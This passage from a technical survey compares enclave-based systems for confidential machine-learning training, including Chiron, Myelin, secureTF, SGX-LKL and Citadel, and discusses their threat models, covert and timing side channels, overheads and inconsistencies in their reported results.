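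Chiron prevents this by running the exchange in its own thread, alongside the training. The thread repeatedly sleeps for a set time and then exchanges messages of a fixed size, without ever waiting for the training. It relies on the host's clock, which may be wrong, but the host cannot see the records, so the timing it chooses cannot depend on them. If the data do not fit in the enclave, Chiron loads them in chunks, also at a fixed rate. Each new chunk replaces the old one whether or not the provider's code has finished with it, so the provider has to choose a rate that leaves enough time.

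A fixed rate makes the parameters more stale because it adds a delay between fetching them and starting a training step, and another between finishing the step and returning the changes.

### What the experiments measured

Hunt and colleagues trained a nine-layer network with 2.3 million parameters on the CIFAR-10 images, making 60 passes over the data. They compared unprotected Theano to several versions of Chiron. One version exchanged parameters around every training step, which reveals the timing of the steps. The others exchanged them at fixed rates based on the average step length. The table gives the test accuracy and the training time in hours for each.

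| Enclaves | No protection | Chiron, exchange around each step | Chiron, fixed rate, three per average step | Chiron, fixed rate, one per average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.56%, 9.70 | 89.38%, 10.07 | 89.17%, 9.92 | 88.98%, 9.69 |
| 4 | 88.89%, 6.09 | 88.97%, 6.86 | 88.38%, 6.59 | 88.07%, 6.74 |
| 8 on one machine | 88.52%, 3.14 | 88.28%, 3.79 | 86.66%, 3.91 | 81.09%, 3.73 |
| 8 on two machines | 88.41%, 3.18 | 88.05%, 3.68 | 86.90%, 3.57 | 84.63%, 3.66 |

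Hunt and colleagues report that the version without a fixed rate took 4–20% longer than unprotected training. Most of the extra time came from page faults, which force the processor to leave the enclave and return. Fixing the rate changed the time very little but lowered the accuracy, especially with eight enclaves. With three exchanges per step, accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points with two enclaves and 1.9 with eight on one machine. With one exchange per step, it fell by 7.4 points in the worst case, although in the text Hunt and colleagues describe the decrease as up to 6%. With two and with four enclaves, two exchanges per step gave slightly lower accuracy than one, so differences of about half a point may be due to chance.

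The larger test used 16 enclaves and ImageNetLite, a selection of 250,000 photographs in 200 categories. With three exchanges per step, the model trained with Chiron got its first guess right for 52.41% of the test images, compared with 55.12% without protection. According to the paper's text, Chiron slowed this training by 16%, but the results table lists it as slightly faster, at 38.85 hours against 39.83. The paper also estimates the cost of renting processors at $43.12 with Chiron and $36.19 without, which implies a slowdown of about 19%. Since these figures don't agree, the CIFAR-10 results are the better guide to Chiron's overhead. Queries to the finished model took less than 1% longer with Chiron.

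All of the Chiron times are estimates, not measurements of complete runs inside real enclaves. Chiron needs the second version of SGX, which allows an enclave's memory layout to change while it runs, and no processor on the market supported it. Hunt and colleagues ran the software on ordinary machines and counted how often it would have left the enclave. They multiplied the counts by delays of three to four microseconds, measured on a laptop with the first version of SGX, and added the result to the running time.

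This performance model probably leaves out some of the overhead. Hunt and colleagues list penalties for leaving the enclave but do not mention one for moving data in and out of the limited protected memory. The ImageNetLite training images take up about 11 GB at 128 by 128 pixels and three bytes per pixel. That is nearly 700 MB for each of the 16 enclaves, far above the 128 MB limit of early SGX machines. The limit matters less today, since Mo and colleagues list up to 512 GB for SGX on recent server processors. Any comparison of Chiron's speed with that of a system measured on real hardware still has to allow for the difference in method.

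### The leaks that remain

Hunt and colleagues concede that the provider's code can still signal to the host in several ways specific to Chiron. It can vary the number of training steps, the total training time, or when it sends the coordination message in the design stage. It can also refuse to finish or deliberately produce a bad model. The provider can't see the model, but it might notice if the hospital complains or asks for another.

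If the code can choose among $N$ outcomes that the host can tell apart, its choice carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. For example, if it can stop after any of 1,024 different numbers of steps, the number it picks carries 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. That is enough for ten yes-or-no facts about one patient. The hospital would have trouble noticing. A step took roughly three seconds in the CIFAR-10 test with two enclaves, so even 1,023 extra steps would add less than an hour to a ten-hour run. Choosing among 256 recognizable times for the coordination message would add another 8 bits. Hunt and colleagues estimate that such channels can leak dozens of bits.

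Dozens of bits are few compared with a hospital's records, but repeated runs make the leak worse. In the Ryoan paper, Hunt and colleagues warn that a program with access to random numbers can leak a randomly chosen bit each time it receives the same input, until the whole input has leaked. In Chiron the provider would not need randomness, because its code can fetch new settings from the network in each initialize stage. The provider could use these settings to make the code leak the first ten bits in one run and the next ten in the following run.

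The standard defence is to restrict the possible running times. If training can end only at one of eight preset times, the finishing time can reveal at most three bits, and with one permitted time it reveals none. Short runs then have to wait for the next permitted time. Letting the hospital set the number of steps, which Chiron could easily support, would help less, because the provider's code could still make individual steps slower. The coordination message is easier to avoid. The hospital can send the same random sample of records to every enclave, and if the provider's method always makes the same choice from the same sample, the enclaves will agree without a message.

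The hardware leaves far wider channels open. The operating system can trace page accesses, and the provider's code can touch pages in any order. If the code touches one page to send a zero and another to send a one, and each page fault takes ten microseconds, it could send roughly 100,000 bits a second. At that rate, it could leak all the CIFAR-10 training images in about three and a half hours, less time than the training took with two or four enclaves. The code could use caches and the processor's performance counters in similar ways. Both papers place these channels outside their threat models and express the hope that hardware makers will close them. On the SGX processors of the time, Chiron could therefore stop hostile training code from leaking data through software interfaces, but it could not stop a provider that also modified its operating system.

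### Checking code that nobody may read

OblivML closes the page channel by making the program data-oblivious, but someone has to verify that it is. Hunt and colleagues argue that this verification is impossible in Chiron because the provider's code is secret. Chiron's flexibility is another obstacle, because the provider's code may choose a model based on the records and stop training when the model is good enough. These choices change the running time and the memory accesses, so a fully oblivious version would have to give them up or hide them by always doing as much computation as the most demanding choice requires.

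A program inside the enclave can check the provider's code while keeping it secret. *Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) presents such a checker. The provider uses a special compiler that inserts a short test before each operation that could write outside the enclave or jump to an unexpected place. The checker then goes through the compiled program inside the enclave and rejects it if any of these tests are missing. The hospital never sees the program, but it can inspect the checker, which is public and has about 2,000 lines of code, and verify it by attestation. The compiled checker takes up 1.9 MB, compared with about 19 MB for the main Native Client library in Ryoan.

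A host that traces page accesses has to interrupt the enclave constantly, so the checker can also require the program to count interruptions and shut down if there are too many. With all the tests in place, programs ran about 20% slower on average. These tests make some side channels harder to use, but Liu and colleagues do not claim to stop them all, and their checker does not verify that a program is data-oblivious.

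Two other systems enforce obliviousness without showing the code to the data owner. *BliMe* (ElAtali, Gunn and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system, DOVE, which converts a program into a restricted form. A trusted interpreter inside the enclave verifies that the converted program is data-oblivious and then runs it. BliMe itself puts the check in the processor, which tags secret data and everything it computes from them. If a tagged value would decide a branch, a memory address or the duration of an instruction, the program faults. Even malicious code that nobody has read therefore cannot leak secret data through its memory accesses.

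In simulations, an optimized version of BliMe slowed standard test programs by 8% on average, while the prototype slowed them by 23%. But the hospital's provider would need new processors, because BliMe exists only as a research design. The provider's code would also have to choose the model and the number of steps without using the records. BliMe also stops any calculation that combines data with different tags, so the five hospitals could not pool their records unless they shared a tag.

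### Later sandboxes

More recent systems confine untrusted code inside confidential virtual machines, whose operating system can help separate programs. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several parties in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*. They point out that Ryoan handles one user's request at a time, whereas many joint projects need long-running work on data from several owners. In 2cVM, each party's code runs in its own sandbox. A document that nobody can change after the start lists the parties, the permitted connections between their programs and who may receive the results, and attestation covers this document too. The combined protection had almost no effect on running time in some cases and roughly doubled it in others, depending mainly on how irregularly a program accessed memory. *Cabin* (2024) uses privilege levels in AMD's processors to confine untrusted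 programs and excludes side channels and hardware attacks from its threat model.

*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) presents CITADEL++, which sandboxes secret training code and gives it much less freedom than Chiron does. For every training step, CITADEL++ starts a new process with a clean file system and only the records for that step. The process can communicate only with the trusted program that started it, so it cannot collect information about patients from one step to the next. With batches of 64 examples, the sandbox slowed a small digit-recognition network by 44.3% but a 12-layer language model by only 3.6%, because calculation takes up more of a larger model's training time.

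CITADEL++ also prevents the company from training again without the hospitals' involvement. A trusted service releases the keys to the hospitals' data for one training session and then discards them. Like Hunt and colleagues, Chen and colleagues leave covert and side channels out of scope. But they cannot rely on Chiron's rule that only the data's owner may query the model, because in CITADEL++ the model belongs to the company that wrote the code. CITADEL++ therefore adds random noise to the gradients before the company's code can combine them, so that the model reveals little about any one patient.

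## Myelin: the finished model must not reveal the data either

In Myelin, the finished model goes to a party that supplied none of the data. Suppose the five hospitals agree to let a software company train a sepsis model on their records. The company designs the network and wants exclusive use of it. Under Chiron's rule, only the data's owner may query the model, so the company could not use it. Hynes and colleagues therefore combine the enclave with differential privacy. The company can keep the parameters and query the model without limit, and what it learns about any one patient should stay within a bound that the hospitals accepted in advance.

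The enclave also lets the hospitals enforce the bound. Differentially private training adds random noise, which usually makes a model less accurate, so a company training on its own machines would be tempted to add less than it had promised. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving ML Using TVM* (2018), a post on the website of Apache TVM, the compiler Myelin uses, gives this temptation as a reason to run such training in an enclave. The hospitals can check by attestation that the program adding the noise is the one they approved.

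### Who distrusts whom

Hynes and colleagues assume that the hospitals supply honest data and that the host does not refuse service, but otherwise treat every party as actively malicious. Each hospital uploads an encrypted dataset to a storage service and sets up an interface that gives decrypted records only to enclaves the hospital has approved. The hospital approves an enclave after verifying the training algorithm, by hand or automatically, so the company, unlike a Chiron provider, can't keep that algorithm secret from the hospitals.

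The machine may belong to a cloud company or to the software company itself, and its owner has all the host's usual powers. A cloud company might also want to steal the parameters and use the model without accepting the hospitals' terms.

Hynes and colleagues assume that nobody can observe the inside of the processor, including its registers and caches. This is optimistic for caches, because a host can fill the cache with its own data, let the enclave run, and then check which of the host's entries the enclave displaced. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann et al., 2026) describes this attack, which needs only software. Myelin should still resist much of it, because a data-oblivious program displaces the same cache entries whatever the records contain.

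In other respects, Myelin defends against more than its assumptions require. Hynes and colleagues assume that the hospitals supply honest data, yet they warn that an attacker who crafts malicious inputs could learn a hidden value by timing a maximum operation. They also defend against differences in how long a single calculation takes, which OblivML left out of scope.

### One training step

The enclave first proves its identity to every hospital and sets all the parameters to random values. Then it repeats the following steps:

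1. It requests a fixed-size chunk of records from every hospital and waits until all the chunks have arrived. The pattern of messages is therefore the same in every round.
2. It runs the records through the network to obtain predictions. This is the forward pass.
3. It works backwards from the errors and computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record.
4. It clips the gradients, which means shortening any gradient longer than an agreed bound $B$.
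5. It adds Gaussian noise, random numbers that follow a bell curve.
6. It averages the noisy gradients over a "lot", a group of records that may span several batches, and changes the parameters by ordinary gradient descent.

Clipping and noise together turn each gradient into

$$\tilde g_i = g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{B}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; \frac{2B^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{5}{4\delta}\right),$$

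where $\lVert g_i \rVert$ is the gradient's length and $\mathcal{N}(0, v)$ stands for fresh noise with mean 0 and variance $v$ in each entry.

Suppose a model has two parameters and one record's gradient is $(3, 4)$, which has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. With $B = 1$, clipping divides it by 5 to give $(0.6, 0.8)$, which points in the same direction and has length 1. A gradient of $(0.3, 0.4)$ has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Without clipping, one very unusual patient's gradient could be hundreds of times longer than the others, and hiding that patient's effect on the model would take an enormous amount of noise.

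With $B = 1$, $\varepsilon = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of about 1.2. Draws of −1.3 and 1.1 would turn $(0.6, 0.8)$ into $(-0.7, 1.9)$, which points in a very different direction. Training still works because independent errors mostly cancel in an average. Hynes and colleagues average over lots of 1,024 records, which divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{1{,}024} = 32$, reducing it to about 0.04.

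The formula assumes that one patient can change the sum of the gradients by at most $B$. That is correct if the two datasets in the definition of differential privacy are identical except that one has an extra patient. If one patient replaces another, the sum can change by up to $2B$, and the same guarantee requires twice the noise.

In the paper, Hynes and colleagues add noise to every record's gradient before averaging, but in a set of slides, *Fast & Faster Privacy-Preserving ML in Secure Hardware Enclaves*, they average first and add noise once. Adding noise of the given size once to the sum of the clipped gradients is enough to protect the finished model. Adding it to each of 1,024 gradients leaves 32 times as much noise in the result.

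The formula also covers only one step, and the privacy losses of all the steps accumulate. The experiments use the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so one pass takes about 49 steps, and the 40 passes for one of the networks take nearly 2,000. The simplest rule is to add up the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of all the steps. To stay within a total of $\varepsilon = 4$, each step could then use only about 0.002, and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 3,000 times $B$, enough to obscure the sum of 1,024 clipped gradients.

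Myelin instead uses a method called the moments accountant, which tracks how privacy loss is distributed over the whole training run. The privacy loss for a given result is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with a certain patient's data and its probability without that data. Unusually large losses rarely occur in every step, so the total grows much more slowly than the sum of the worst cases, and training needs much less noise.

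Part of this saving depends on keeping the random sampling hidden, the effect Sasy and Ohrimenko exploit. Hynes and colleagues don't explain how the enclave hides its choice of records from the storage services that hold the hospitals' files. Kirschte and colleagues, who train decision trees, have the enclave read every record in every round and cancel the contributions of those outside the sample. For a million records, this takes about eight seconds per tree.

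The noise must also stay secret, because anyone who learns it can subtract it. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) shows experimentally that the Gaussian noise generators in the widely used NumPy and PyTorch libraries leak information about the noise through the way computers round numbers. This exposes models trained with Opacus, Facebook's library for differential privacy. Some generators designed to avoid the rounding problem leak through their running time instead, because they simulate a series of coin tosses and the number of tosses depends on the size of the noise. Kirschte and colleagues use a generator whose running time does not depend on the result. Hynes and colleagues do not say which generator Myelin uses.

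### Max pooling and labels

Hynes and colleagues build on OblivML's oblivious operations. For labels they do as OblivML does and write to every place in the label vector.

Max pooling takes more care. Suppose an image patch contains the values 3, 7, 2 and 5. An oblivious version starts with 3 as the maximum and compares the current maximum with each of the other values in turn, using a conditional move to keep the larger one. It makes three comparisons whatever the values are, and here it ends with 7. When training sends a gradient back through the patch, only the position that held the 7 should receive it. Writing to that position alone would reveal where the largest value was, so the program must write to all four positions, with zeros in the other three.

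Myelin splits each large calculation across several threads, which only the host can start, so it must also prevent leaks through them. The enclave requests a number of threads that does not depend on the data, and it waits until all of them have entered before it computes anything.

### Numbers close to zero

Two runs with the same instructions and addresses can still take different amounts of time. Differential privacy does not hide these differences, because it covers only what the program releases. In a deliberately extreme test, Kirschte and colleagues trained many tree models on sets of three records, with and without one extra record, using a method that satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Running time alone let an attacker detect the extra record in 29% of cases, with false alarms in 0.2%. An attacker who saw only the models could have detected it in about 0.22%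 of cases at the same false-alarm rate.

The time in that test depended on the number of records, but it can also depend on their values. A computer stores a decimal number as a string of digits and a power of two. In single precision, the 32-bit format common in machine learning, the smallest number that fits the normal pattern is about $1.18 \times 10^{-38}$. Smaller numbers, down to about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, need a special encoding and are called subnormal. Many processors handle them slowly. In *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing*, Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues report that a multiplication on an Intel Core i7 took 4 clock cycles with two normal numbers and over 200 with a subnormal one. Multiplying two normal numbers is also slow if the result is subnormal. In their demonstration, the same code took 0.2 seconds on normal numbers and 4.3 seconds on subnormal ones.

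They used the delay to read the contents of other websites through Firefox. They also broke the guarantee of Fuzz, a differentially private database whose designers had taken great care to prevent timing leaks.

*BlackJack* (2023) explains how the same delay can reveal the weights of a neural network. The attacker feeds the network smaller and smaller inputs $x$ and measures when the product $x \cdot w$ becomes slow to compute. If that happens once $x$ falls below $2.36 \times 10^{-37}$, the weight $w$ must be about $1.18 \times 10^{-38} / (2.36 \times 10^{-37}) = 0.05$. After finding all the weights in the first layer, the attacker can go on to the next. *Subnormal Number Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* demonstrates a software-only timing attack on networks whose weights take only two values.

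Myelin avoids subnormal values by adding a small random number to the data and the parameters. Hynes and colleagues give its size as $1^{-10}$, which equals 1 and is surely a misprint for $10^{-10}$. The parameters need no separate treatment because the privacy noise already moves them away from zero.

But the products of such numbers can become subnormal again. Three factors of $10^{-10}$ give $10^{-30}$, but four give $10^{-40}$, which is below the limit. A network will rarely multiply four numbers that small in a row. With weights of about 0.01, a signal that starts at $10^{-10}$ becomes subnormal only after 14 multiplications. Each neuron also adds up many products, and one larger product keeps the sum normal.

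Subnormal numbers are more likely to arise in the last layer. To turn a network's scores into probabilities, a program usually computes an exponential of each score's distance from the highest one. If a class scores 90 points below the highest, the result is $e^{-90}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-40}$, which is subnormal even if every input and weight is well within the normal range. Backpropagation then multiplies such small probabilities by other small numbers, and the program adds the privacy noise only to the finished gradient, too late to help. The remedy therefore protects the numbers that enter the network but not all those computed from them. Hynes and colleagues report no timing test of the remedy.

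A simpler defence is to set two switches in the processor that replace subnormal numbers with zero. This removed the slowdown on every processor that Andrysco and colleagues tested, though they caution that the result is not guaranteed. Kohlbrenner and Shacham, in *On the effectiveness of mitigations against floating-point timing channels*, later found that other kinds of values also make calculations faster or slower, and that which values do this varies by processor.

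Kirschte and colleagues avoid the problem by never using the processor's ordinary decimal arithmetic on sensitive values. They adapted a library by Andrysco and colleagues that builds every calculation from whole-number instructions that run in constant time. In the original library, a multiplication takes 43 cycles, about ten times as long as an ordinary one. This slowdown matters less for decision trees than for a neural network, which spends most of its time multiplying.

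### A library with only the needed operations

An enclave cannot start threads or read files by itself, so standard machine-learning software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow won't run in one directly. One solution is to add a layer that imitates the missing parts of the operating system. Hynes and colleagues estimate that running OpenBLAS, a standard library for matrix arithmetic, this way would add over 100,000 lines of code to the trusted computing base.

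Myelin uses a compiler called TVM instead. The company describes its network and how to train it, and TVM generates a library that contains only the operations this network needs and is small enough to fit in enclave memory. The rest of Myelin's runtime, which manages memory and threads for the generated code, is about 1,500 lines of Rust, a language whose rules prevent many common memory errors.

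The 1,500 lines exclude TVM and the code it generates, which also runs in the enclave. An error in TVM could turn an oblivious selection back into a branch, so the hospitals have to trust TVM or examine the generated code. Myelin's enclave still holds less code than Chiron's, which has to include a compiler. With Myelin, the company can compile the network beforehand, and attestation covers the result.

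TVM also makes clipping more efficient. Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients in a batch, so most frameworks never compute them separately. To get them separately, a programmer has to copy every parameter once for each record and run the records through the network one at a time. VGG9, the nine-layer network from the Chiron experiments, has 2.3 million four-byte parameters, so separate gradients for a batch of 128 images would fill about 1.2 GB, roughly nine times the protected memory of early SGX machines. TVM lets the programmer postpone the summing until after the gradients are clipped and noise is added. Myelin then fuses the clipping, noise addition and summing into one operation, which saves time and avoids some of the extra memory.

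### How fast is it?

Hynes and colleagues trained VGG9 and ResNet-32, a narrower network with 32 layers, on CIFAR-10 with privacy parameters $\varepsilon = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The table shows the times from the paper next to the speeds from the slides.

| Network | System | Paper: minutes per pass | Slides: images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG9 | No protection | 6.12 | 27.2 |
| VGG9 | Myelin, one enclave | 6.68 | 21.3 |
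| VGG9 | Chiron, four enclaves | 6.74 | 24.7 |
| ResNet-32 | No protection | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| ResNet-32 | Myelin, one enclave | 12.9 | 12.4 |

Hynes and colleagues report that Myelin slowed training by 9% for VGG9 and 5% for ResNet-32. They expected a low overhead because the program spends most of its time in short loops that seldom leave the enclave or wait for encrypted memory. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 84.4% for VGG9 and from 92.4% to 90.8% for ResNet-32, surprisingly small losses for this level of privacy.

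There is reason to doubt these times. The only processor the paper names is the Xeon E5-2690 v4. Intel's specification for it lists no SGX, and it belongs to the generation before Skylake, the first with SGX. Hynes and colleagues don't explain how they ran enclaves on it. They may have simulated them, in which case the times would probably leave out the delays of entering and leaving an enclave and of encrypting memory.

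The paper's results are also hard to reconcile. VGG9 takes 6.68 minutes per pass with or without differential privacy, even though clipping and adding noise should take extra time. For ResNet-32, Myelin without differential privacy takes 11.4 minutes, which is faster than the same network with no protection.

The slides show a higher overhead, with Myelin taking 28% longer than unprotected training for VGG9 and 10% longer for ResNet-32. The unprotected speeds match the paper's times only if a pass covers 10,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, rather than the 50,000 used for training. Myelin's speeds don't match the paper's times with either image count.

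#### The comparison with Chiron

Hynes and colleagues conclude that a single Myelin enclave is faster and more accurate than four Chiron enclaves. The difference in time is less than 1% and depends on the version of Chiron. They compare against the version that exchanges parameters once per average training step, which took 6.74 minutes per pass. With three exchanges per step, Hunt and colleagues needed only 6.59 minutes. In the slides, Chiron is faster than Myelin, processing 24.7 images per second compared with 21.3.

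Comparing the systems by number of enclaves is also misleading, because one Myelin enclave can use all the cores of a processor, and the processor in the tests had 14. A Chiron enclave trains on a single thread, so four of them use only about four cores. Hunt and colleagues used machines with eight and four cores, and a pass took less than four minutes when they ran eight enclaves on the eight-core machine. Chiron's times also include estimated delays for hardware that did not yet exist.

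Neither system used differential privacy in this comparison because Chiron doesn't offer it. Myelin's model reached 89.5% accuracy and Chiron's 88.1%. Hynes and colleagues attribute the gap to stale parameters in Chiron's parallel workers. They expect four Myelin enclaves to lose a similar amount of accuracy and train nearly four times as fast, but they did not test this.

Enclaves are so much faster than cryptographic methods, however, that such details don't change the comparison. Gazelle, which makes predictions on encrypted data, processed 0.08 images per second with a small network, while Myelin processed 1,111 with the same network. These figures cover only prediction, not training.

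At 12.9 minutes per pass, the 75 passes for ResNet-32 take about 16 hours. In the paper's conclusion, Hynes and colleagues mention that training on an untrusted graphics chip would be much faster, with some loss of accuracy, but they report no such experiment. In the slides, they note that no graphics chip yet has an enclave, and they propose building one on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

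## Later processor-based systems: whole frameworks, split roles and traceable data

OblivML, Chiron and Myelin each require a training program written specially for the system. But hospitals that want to train a model often already have a working program, built on a standard framework such as Google's TensorFlow. Some later systems run such a program unchanged. Others still need special software, but change who has to trust whom. Most of these later systems date from 2018 to 2021, when SGX machines offered about 90 to 170 MB of protected memory. Recent server processors offer far more, so the speeds below are mainly of historical interest.

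### Running TensorFlow unchanged

*SECURETF* (Le Quoc, Gregor and colleagues, 2021) describes a commercial system that runs existing TensorFlow programs inside SGX enclaves. The customer does not trust the cloud company, which may control all the software outside the enclave, tamper with the network and probe the wires to memory. For training, the customer supplies the data, the code and the model, so secureTF has no sandbox to protect the data from the code.

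secureTF builds on SCONE to supply the operating-system services that an enclave lacks. SCONE replaces the standard C library, through which most programs request files, memory and network connections. Threads outside the enclave carry out the requests, and the new library checks the results for known attacks. One component encrypts files before they reach the disk, and another encrypts all network traffic. The TensorFlow program needs no changes.

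The enclave measurement used for attestation covers only the code present at the start, but Python programs load many of their libraries while running. secureTF therefore has to authenticate each of these libraries when it loads. It also runs an attestation service in a separate enclave, which checks new workers and gives them their keys. This takes about 17 milliseconds per worker, compared with 325 through Intel's service over the internet.

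Le Quoc and colleagues trained a model on the MNIST digits with up to three servers, using real SGX hardware. Training took roughly 14 times as long as with ordinary TensorFlow. They then ran the same software in simulation, without SGX and its memory limit. Training was still 6 times slower with network encryption and 2.3 times slower without it, partly because of a scheduling fault in SCONE that its developers later fixed. Le Quoc and colleagues concluded that deep learning inside SGX was not yet feasible, but that making predictions was.

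Four customers were using secureTF in production in 2021. In one deployment, several hospitals were training a model together to diagnose brain tumours. Each hospital trained on its own machines and sent only its model's parameters to the enclaves, which combined them. The slowest part of the work therefore ran outside SGX. secureTF does not protect against denial of service or attacks that use cache timing, speculative execution or memory access patterns.

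### Hiding disk and network activity

Even when files are encrypted, the host sees which parts of the disk a program reads and when. If each patient's scans are stored in a separate region of the disk, the host can tell when the program uses a particular patient's data. *SGX-LKL* (Priebe, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2019) is designed to hide this activity for any Linux program. It assumes that the program's owner trusts the program but not the host.

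SGX-LKL puts much of the Linux operating system inside the enclave, including the file system and the network software. The enclave then needs only seven kinds of request to the host. Two read and write disk blocks, two receive and send network packets, and the others deal with network events, hardware exceptions and the time. Priebe and colleagues counted the requests that three earlier systems needed:

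| System | Kinds of request to the host |
|---|---|
| Panoply | 302 |
| Graphene-SGX | 38 |
| Haven | 24 |
| SGX-LKL | 7 |

On first-generation SGX, SGX-LKL needs an eighth request, because only the host can change the permissions on memory pages there.

SGX-LKL hides the timing of disk operations by performing one read and one write at fixed intervals, every 0.1 milliseconds in the experiments. It accesses a dummy block when the program has no request pending, and delays requests that exceed the fixed rate. Each block holds 4 KB, so the program can read at most about 41 MB a second, while the test machine's disk could deliver 510 MB a second.

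SGX-LKL first puts the disk blocks in a random order to hide which ones it accesses. It keeps each block it reads in enclave memory, so a second request for the same block doesn't reach the disk. If it discards a block and later needs it again, it shuffles the disk before rereading the block so that the host cannot recognise the repeated access. On the network, SGX-LKL sends packets of one size at a constant rate, using dummy packets to fill the gaps.

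The paper's abstract reports a 21% overhead for TensorFlow training. The figure comes from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10 on one machine without SGX hardware. It processed 21% fewer images per second than with ordinary TensorFlow, so training took about 27% longer. AlexNet processes images quickly and has to wait for the disk. ResNets, which compute longer on each image, ran at almost normal speed. When four workers trained together, hiding the network traffic cut their throughput to 34% of normal.

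Priebe and colleagues ran five general computing benchmarks on real SGX hardware, but did not train TensorFlow models on it. The benchmark that slowed most took 21 times as long as normal, mainly because its data did not fit in protected memory.

SGX-LKL excludes cache attacks, page-fault tracing and processor flaws from its threat model. So even if the host can't tell which scan the program fetched from the disk, it might still learn something about that scan from the program's memory accesses. The host can also still see hardware exceptions.

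Development of SGX-LKL seems to have stopped. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last code change to December 2022, and its May 2025 record lists 174 unresolved issues.

### What the extra trusted code buys and costs

Running an unmodified framework avoids the work of rewriting the program and the errors that rewriting can introduce. Putting more of the operating system inside the enclave also leaves the host fewer requests to observe or answer falsely. Panoply keeps even the C library outside the enclave, so it has little trusted code but has to check 302 kinds of request.

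However, any bug in the trusted code may expose the data, and the hospitals or their auditor have much more code to examine. With early SGX, extra code also used up scarce memory. Le Quoc and colleagues classified one image in 49.8 seconds with full TensorFlow, whose program file is 87.4 MB, and in 0.7 seconds with a reduced 1.9 MB version that can only make predictions.

In *Plinius*, Yuhala, Felber and colleagues (2021) argue for adapting a small framework by hand. They chose Darknet, which is written in C, and moved tasks that need no protection, such as reading the settings file, out of the enclave. They say this reduced the trusted code by about 44%. That figure is relative to Plinius's own total of 28,450 lines, of which 15,900 run in the enclave, not to the trusted code in SCONE or Graphene-SGX.

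The Plinius paper also compares running an unmodified library under SCONE with adapting it by hand, using a library that updates stored data. For small updates, the unmodified library was 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as the hand-adapted version. For large ones, the hand-adapted version was 1.6 to 6.9 times as fast as the unmodified library. Saving a neural network involves large updates, so the result supports the choice to adapt the library by hand for Plinius.

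Confidential virtual machines instead add a complete operating system to the trusted code. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes Intel TDX as considerably easier to use than SGX, since complex AI software runs on ordinary Linux. However, the overhead of virtualization can match that of SGX.

Chen and colleagues point out that attestation of a confidential virtual machine typically measures only its firmware, the small program that starts the rest. Whoever runs the machine could load an altered operating system, or log in later and install something, without changing the measurement. In CITADEL++, the firmware contains hashes of the operating system's core and startup files and checks the files against them before loading. A fixed policy removes remote login, and the machine checks the application's files against known hashes as it reads them.

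During attestation on a TDX machine, the processor's report goes to a special SGX enclave from Intel, according to *PAL\*M* (2026), a paper on attestation for large generative models. A hospital that uses TDX therefore still relies on SGX to some extent.

The host may also no longer be a large cloud company. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) considers networks in which many hardware providers rent out their machines, often with TDX processors and protected graphics chips. Each provider keeps its machines in its own building, so the assumption that nobody tampers with the hardware matters even more.

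### Separate enclaves for the data and the model

For the company that wants to train its own model on five hospitals' records, Chiron would run the company's secret code on those records inside a sandbox. *Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the code in two. One part reads the records and computes gradients. This part is public, and the hospitals inspect it. The other part, which uses the gradients to update the model, stays secret but never receives a record.

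Neither the hospitals nor the company trust the cloud provider. The hospitals may try to learn one another's data or steal the model, and the company may try to learn about the patients. But Zhang and colleagues assume that all of them follow the agreed procedure and that everyone trusts TensorFlow and similar public frameworks.

Each hospital has its own training enclave, and the company has an aggregator enclave. A further enclave, whose code everyone can inspect, coordinates them. It prepares random numbers called masks, which add up to zero:

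$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i = 0,$$

where $m_i$ is the mask for hospital $i$ and $N$ is the number of hospitals. A mask contains one number for each entry in the gradient. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. An attestation service, itself in an enclave, checks the other enclaves and gives each one only the keys it needs.
2. Each training enclave loads its hospital's records and the current model. The hospital has seen the code, but with placeholders where the model's parameters and settings will go.
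3. The enclave computes a gradient, adds its mask and sends the result to the aggregator over an encrypted connection.
4. The aggregator adds up the five results. The masks cancel, which leaves the sum of the gradients.
5. The company's secret code uses the sum to update the model. The aggregator encrypts the new model and stores it for the next round.

Here is an example with made-up numbers for a single parameter:

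| Hospital | Gradient | Mask | What the aggregator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| 2 | −2 | −75 | −77 |
| 3 | 3 | 62 | 65 |
| 4 | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| 5 | −4 | −45 | −49 |
| Sum | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The company learns that the sum is 3 but can't work out any one hospital's gradient from the masked numbers. The hospitals don't see the model because it is unencrypted only inside enclaves that they can't read.

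With many hospitals, a single aggregator has many gradients to add. Citadel can instead have the training enclaves pass gradients to one another and add them in stages, so that only the final sum reaches the aggregator. The gradients don't need masks because the hospitals have checked the code in all the training enclaves. With 32 training enclaves, adding in stages shortened each round by 11% to 36%.

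Zhang and colleagues tested Citadel on Microsoft's cloud with real SGX hardware and four models, and compared it to the same software running outside enclaves. For their largest model, with 15.9 million parameters, training took 1.09 times as long with four training enclaves and 1.73 times as long with 32. The slowdowns for the other models fell within this range. The comparison measures the slowdown from SGX, but not from the masks or the extra encryption, which both versions include.

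Citadel excludes side channels, rollback and denial of service. It also doesn't stop the company from extracting information about patients from the model.

#### Citadel and Chiron compared

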